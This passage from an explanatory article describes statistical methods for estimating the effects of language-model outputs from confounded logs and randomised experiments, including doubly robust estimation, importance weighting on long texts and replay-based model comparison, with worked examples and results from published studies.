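In the example, the log's predictions rank the two replies in the wrong order. The last term gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. The weighted errors in the experiment add ½ × 1.6 × 30% − ½ × 0.4 × 50% = 14%, so the total is again 52%. This works for any predictions because the first term subtracts, on average, exactly what the last term adds. So confounding in the log cannot bias the result if the experiment's probabilities are known.

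Bad predictions can still make the estimate noisier. If the predictions from the log had been −60% and −20%, the estimate would still average 52%, but its variance would be about twice what it is without predictions. Lin and colleagues show that the correction reduces the variance when the predictions are reasonably accurate and the developer uses a language model to generate many more texts than the experiment contains.

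### The test with reversed outcomes

Lin and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on two randomised datasets. One contained social media comments that annotators had labelled as hateful or not hateful. For the other, people read short texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. They then used GPT-4 to judge which of two trained models had written the better text.

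On the hate-speech data, DR-CPO won 56.0% of comparisons against a model trained only on predicted outcomes, a method close to ordinary reward-model training. It won 51.8% against CPO, which could be chance. On the Hong Kong data, CPO won 55.9% of comparisons against DR-CPO. The researchers suggest that the ratings were too hard to predict, so DR-CPO's log-style predictions added noise.

To test robustness to confounding, they changed the sign of every Hong Kong rating, so that 60 became −60, and fitted the prediction model to these reversed outcomes. They kept the original ratings for the part of the training that relies on randomisation. They then compared each model with one trained by the same method on correct data:

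| Method | Comparisons won by the version with correct data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes only | 54.6% | 50.6–58.6% |
| DR-CPO | 45.6% | 41.6–49.6% |
| CPO, which uses no predictions | 50.5% | 46.5–54.5% |

Reversed outcomes harmed the method that relied on predictions alone, but DR-CPO did slightly better with them. The theory does not predict this improvement, and Lin and colleagues do not explain it. The intervals account only for variation among the 600 pairs of texts in each comparison, so differences between training runs could explain some of the results.

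The test also differs from a real log because reversing every sign corrupts the outcomes completely, whereas confounding usually distorts some comparisons more than others. The reversed dataset was no larger than the randomised one, so the test does not show how much a very large log would add. GPT-4's judgements agreed only weakly with people's (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although people agreed with each other no better.

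### Importance weights on long texts

The proof that DR-CPO is unbiased assumes that the experiment has some chance of showing each text the model might write. An experiment that draws from 1,000 fixed texts doesn't meet this assumption, because a language model can write countless others. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a problem in practice, partly because developers often fine-tune a model on similar texts first.

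In their tests, they replaced the known probabilities p(x) with estimates from a language model fine-tuned on the experiment's texts, because a text's share of a sample can differ by chance from its theoretical probability. They report that the estimates worked better. However, the guarantee against confounded predictions requires the true probabilities, so it does not strictly cover the models they trained.

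Length causes a further problem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the importance weight is a product of one ratio per word. Suppose each ratio averages 1, has a variance of just 0.05 and is independent of the others. The average squared weight for a text of L words is then 1.05 to the power L. Dividing the number of readers by this figure gives a rough effective sample size. For an experiment with 10,000 readers, the results are:

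| Length of text | Average squared weight | Effective number of readers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 2.7 | 3,800 |
| 100 words | 132 | 76 |
| 200 words | 17,300 | fewer than 1 |

With 200-word texts, a handful of readers would determine the entire estimate. Capping the weights steadies the estimate but reintroduces bias, as it did for the rental listings. Lin and colleagues also had to stabilise their calculated rewards, because the ratios could become too large or too small for a computer to represent.

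Developers can avoid the product by basing the weight on a feature of the answer rather than its exact text. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) notes that the recorded probability of one particular chatbot answer is very small. The developer can instead generate several more answers to the same query and estimate how often they have the feature. If 30% of them contain a list, an answer with a list gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however long it is. Like the natural effect of politeness described earlier, the result includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany lists.

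### When users choose the model

The treatment can also be the model itself. In the example from Jin and Syrgkanis mentioned earlier, a reader's taste for concise prose influences both the choice of model and the rating:

taste → model, taste → rating, model → text → rating

The request, such as an article to summarise, may influence all of these. Suppose half of readers like concise summaries. A concise summary satisfies 90% of them and a detailed one 50%. Among the other readers, a concise summary satisfies 30% and a detailed one 90%. Everyone who likes concise summaries picks model A, and everyone else picks model B:

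| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its summaries that are concise | 90% | 20% |
| Readers satisfied in the log | 86% | 78% |
| Readers satisfied if everyone used this model | 61% | 68% |

The log ranks the models in the wrong order. Jin and Syrgkanis recover the bottom row by combining a randomised experiment with replay, in which the developer runs each model again on stored requests. They make five assumptions:

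1. The experiment assigns models to users at random.
2. Replay produces the same mixture of texts as live use, and the experiment could have produced any text that appears in replay.
3. A user with given tastes would rate a given text the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model.
4. Once the request and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits do not influence the text.
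5. The experiment's requests come from the population the developer cares about.

Under these assumptions, a model's value for a request is the average experimental rating of the texts it would write. With r(x, m) for the average rating of text m in response to request x, the theorem is

value of model a for request x = Σ P(a writes m | x) · r(x, m)

The proof starts by showing that r is free of confounding. Random assignment makes taste unrelated to the model, and under the fourth assumption, taste cannot influence the text in any other way. So among users in the experiment with the same request, taste is unrelated to the text they receive. In the example, concise summaries reach both kinds of reader equally and satisfy 60% of them, while detailed ones satisfy 70%. In the log, concise summaries satisfy 79%, because most of the readers who received one had chosen model A for its concise style.

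The third assumption lets the developer use these ratings to predict what would happen if everyone had the same model. The second gives the probability that each model produces each text. Model A's value is therefore 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 70% = 61%, and model B's is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68%. When there are many requests, the developer averages each model's values over them, and the fifth assumption ensures that this average describes the right population.

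The proof does not use the log, so the log can only help to estimate r more precisely. Replay is not strictly necessary either, because the theorem covers only models in the experiment, and random assignment already identifies their average ratings. In practice, replay helps because each rating of a text helps to evaluate every model that might write something similar. Without replay, an experiment with 20 ratings and 20 models would have about one rating per model.

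The fourth assumption fails in most multi-turn conversations. A user's tastes influence the second message, which influences the second reply, and replay cannot show what the user would have written after a different first reply. The assumption also fails in personalised systems if the model receives user information that the developer has not stored. If the developer stores that information and replays it as part of the request, the theorem can still apply to a single reply. For longer conversations, the developer can assign users to models at random and compare the outcomes directly.

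### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating r. Their first test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarisation systems. A language model had scored every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four imaginary types of user weighted these qualities differently. They used each method to try to pick the best system for new articles. A method's regret is the average difference in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best system and the one it picked.

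The two middle columns below show regret with 2,000 log records and either 20 or 200 randomised ratings. The last column shows how much each method's regret exceeded the best method's, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | What it takes from the log | 20 ratings | 200 ratings | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | Nothing | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 8.8% |
| Log only | The whole reward model | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 7.9% |
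| Pooling | Extra records, weighted by cross-validation | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 4.8% |
| Corrected log | A first estimate, which the experiment corrects | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 7.9% |
| Pooled correction | A first estimate and extra records for correcting it | – | – | 24.0% |
| Learned features | A short numerical description of each text | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 77.6% |

The pooling method here comes from Yang and colleagues, and the log correction follows Kallus and colleagues. With 20 ratings the log appears to help, and with 200 the experiment alone is slightly ahead. This is the expected pattern, but the differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its regret with 20 ratings should not depend on the log's size. Yet its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 log records and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000. That gap of 0.0030 is close to the log's apparent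 advantage of 0.0042 with 20 ratings, and over four times the experiment's advantage of 0.0007 with 200. The figures average 30 runs, but each run had only about ten test articles.

The ranking of methods was also unstable. In a separate comparison with 20 ratings and 2,000 log records, the corrected log had the lowest regret at four of the six strengths of confounding. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the reward to give much more credit to the very best summaries, using the experiment alone gave an average regret of 0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for pooling.

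The log-only method's good results suggest that confounding was mild in this test. All four types of user valued the same four qualities, so a summary that pleased one type probably pleased the others too. The method would do much worse with a log like the one in the two-model example, where users' tastes conflict.

The second test used software bugs and candidate fixes. The reward combined whether a fix worked with how small, local and focused the change was. With 100 randomised ratings and 2,000 log records, the learned features did best when the reward ignored whether the fix worked, with regret 0.0039 lower than the better of pooling and the log alone. This advantage disappeared once success had a weight of about 0.25, and at full weight their regret was 0.0415 higher. The features came from statistics about each change, such as its size, which are little guide to whether the code works.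 In most other settings, the best two methods performed almost equally well.

Jin and Syrgkanis simulated both the log and the experiment by drawing records from the same stored set of real summaries and fixes, using rules they had written for how users choose models. The tests therefore compare estimation methods under known conditions, but do not show whether the five assumptions hold in a live service.

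### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the experiment's standard error and the largest plausible bias remaining after the log is adjusted for recorded confounders. A sensitivity analysis can suggest a range for this bias, and the gap between the log's estimate and the experiment's provides a rough check.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The experiment is precise enough for the decision | Use the experiment alone |
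| The plausible bias is below about one standard error | Pool, with the weight chosen by cross-validation |
| The bias may be larger but probably varies simply with a few recorded features | Learn a correction from the experiment |
| The bias may be large and nobody knows its form | Use the log only for predictions inside a doubly robust estimate, with known probabilities |
| The texts are long | Randomise and weight whole models, broad strategies or features |

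The boundary between the first two rows moves as the experiment grows. An experiment with a standard error of 2 points can benefit from a log with a bias of 1.5 points. With four times as many readers, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and pooling with the same log would probably do harm. A developer who keeps adding randomised data should therefore choose the weight again after each addition.

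The doubly robust estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy when the experiment is small. Jin and Syrgkanis found this when estimating each summarisation system's average score with 200 ratings. Adding the correction to the log-only model reduced its typical error from 0.048 to 0.041, but adding it to the experiment-only model raised the error from 0.081 to 0.153. The correction removed bias from the log-only model but mostly added noise to the experiment-only model.

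If there are enough randomised ratings, the developer should keep some out of the fitting and use them to compare the combined method with the experiment alone. Twenty ratings are too few for this, so the developer then has to decide whether to trust the log based on what they know about how people chose the texts.
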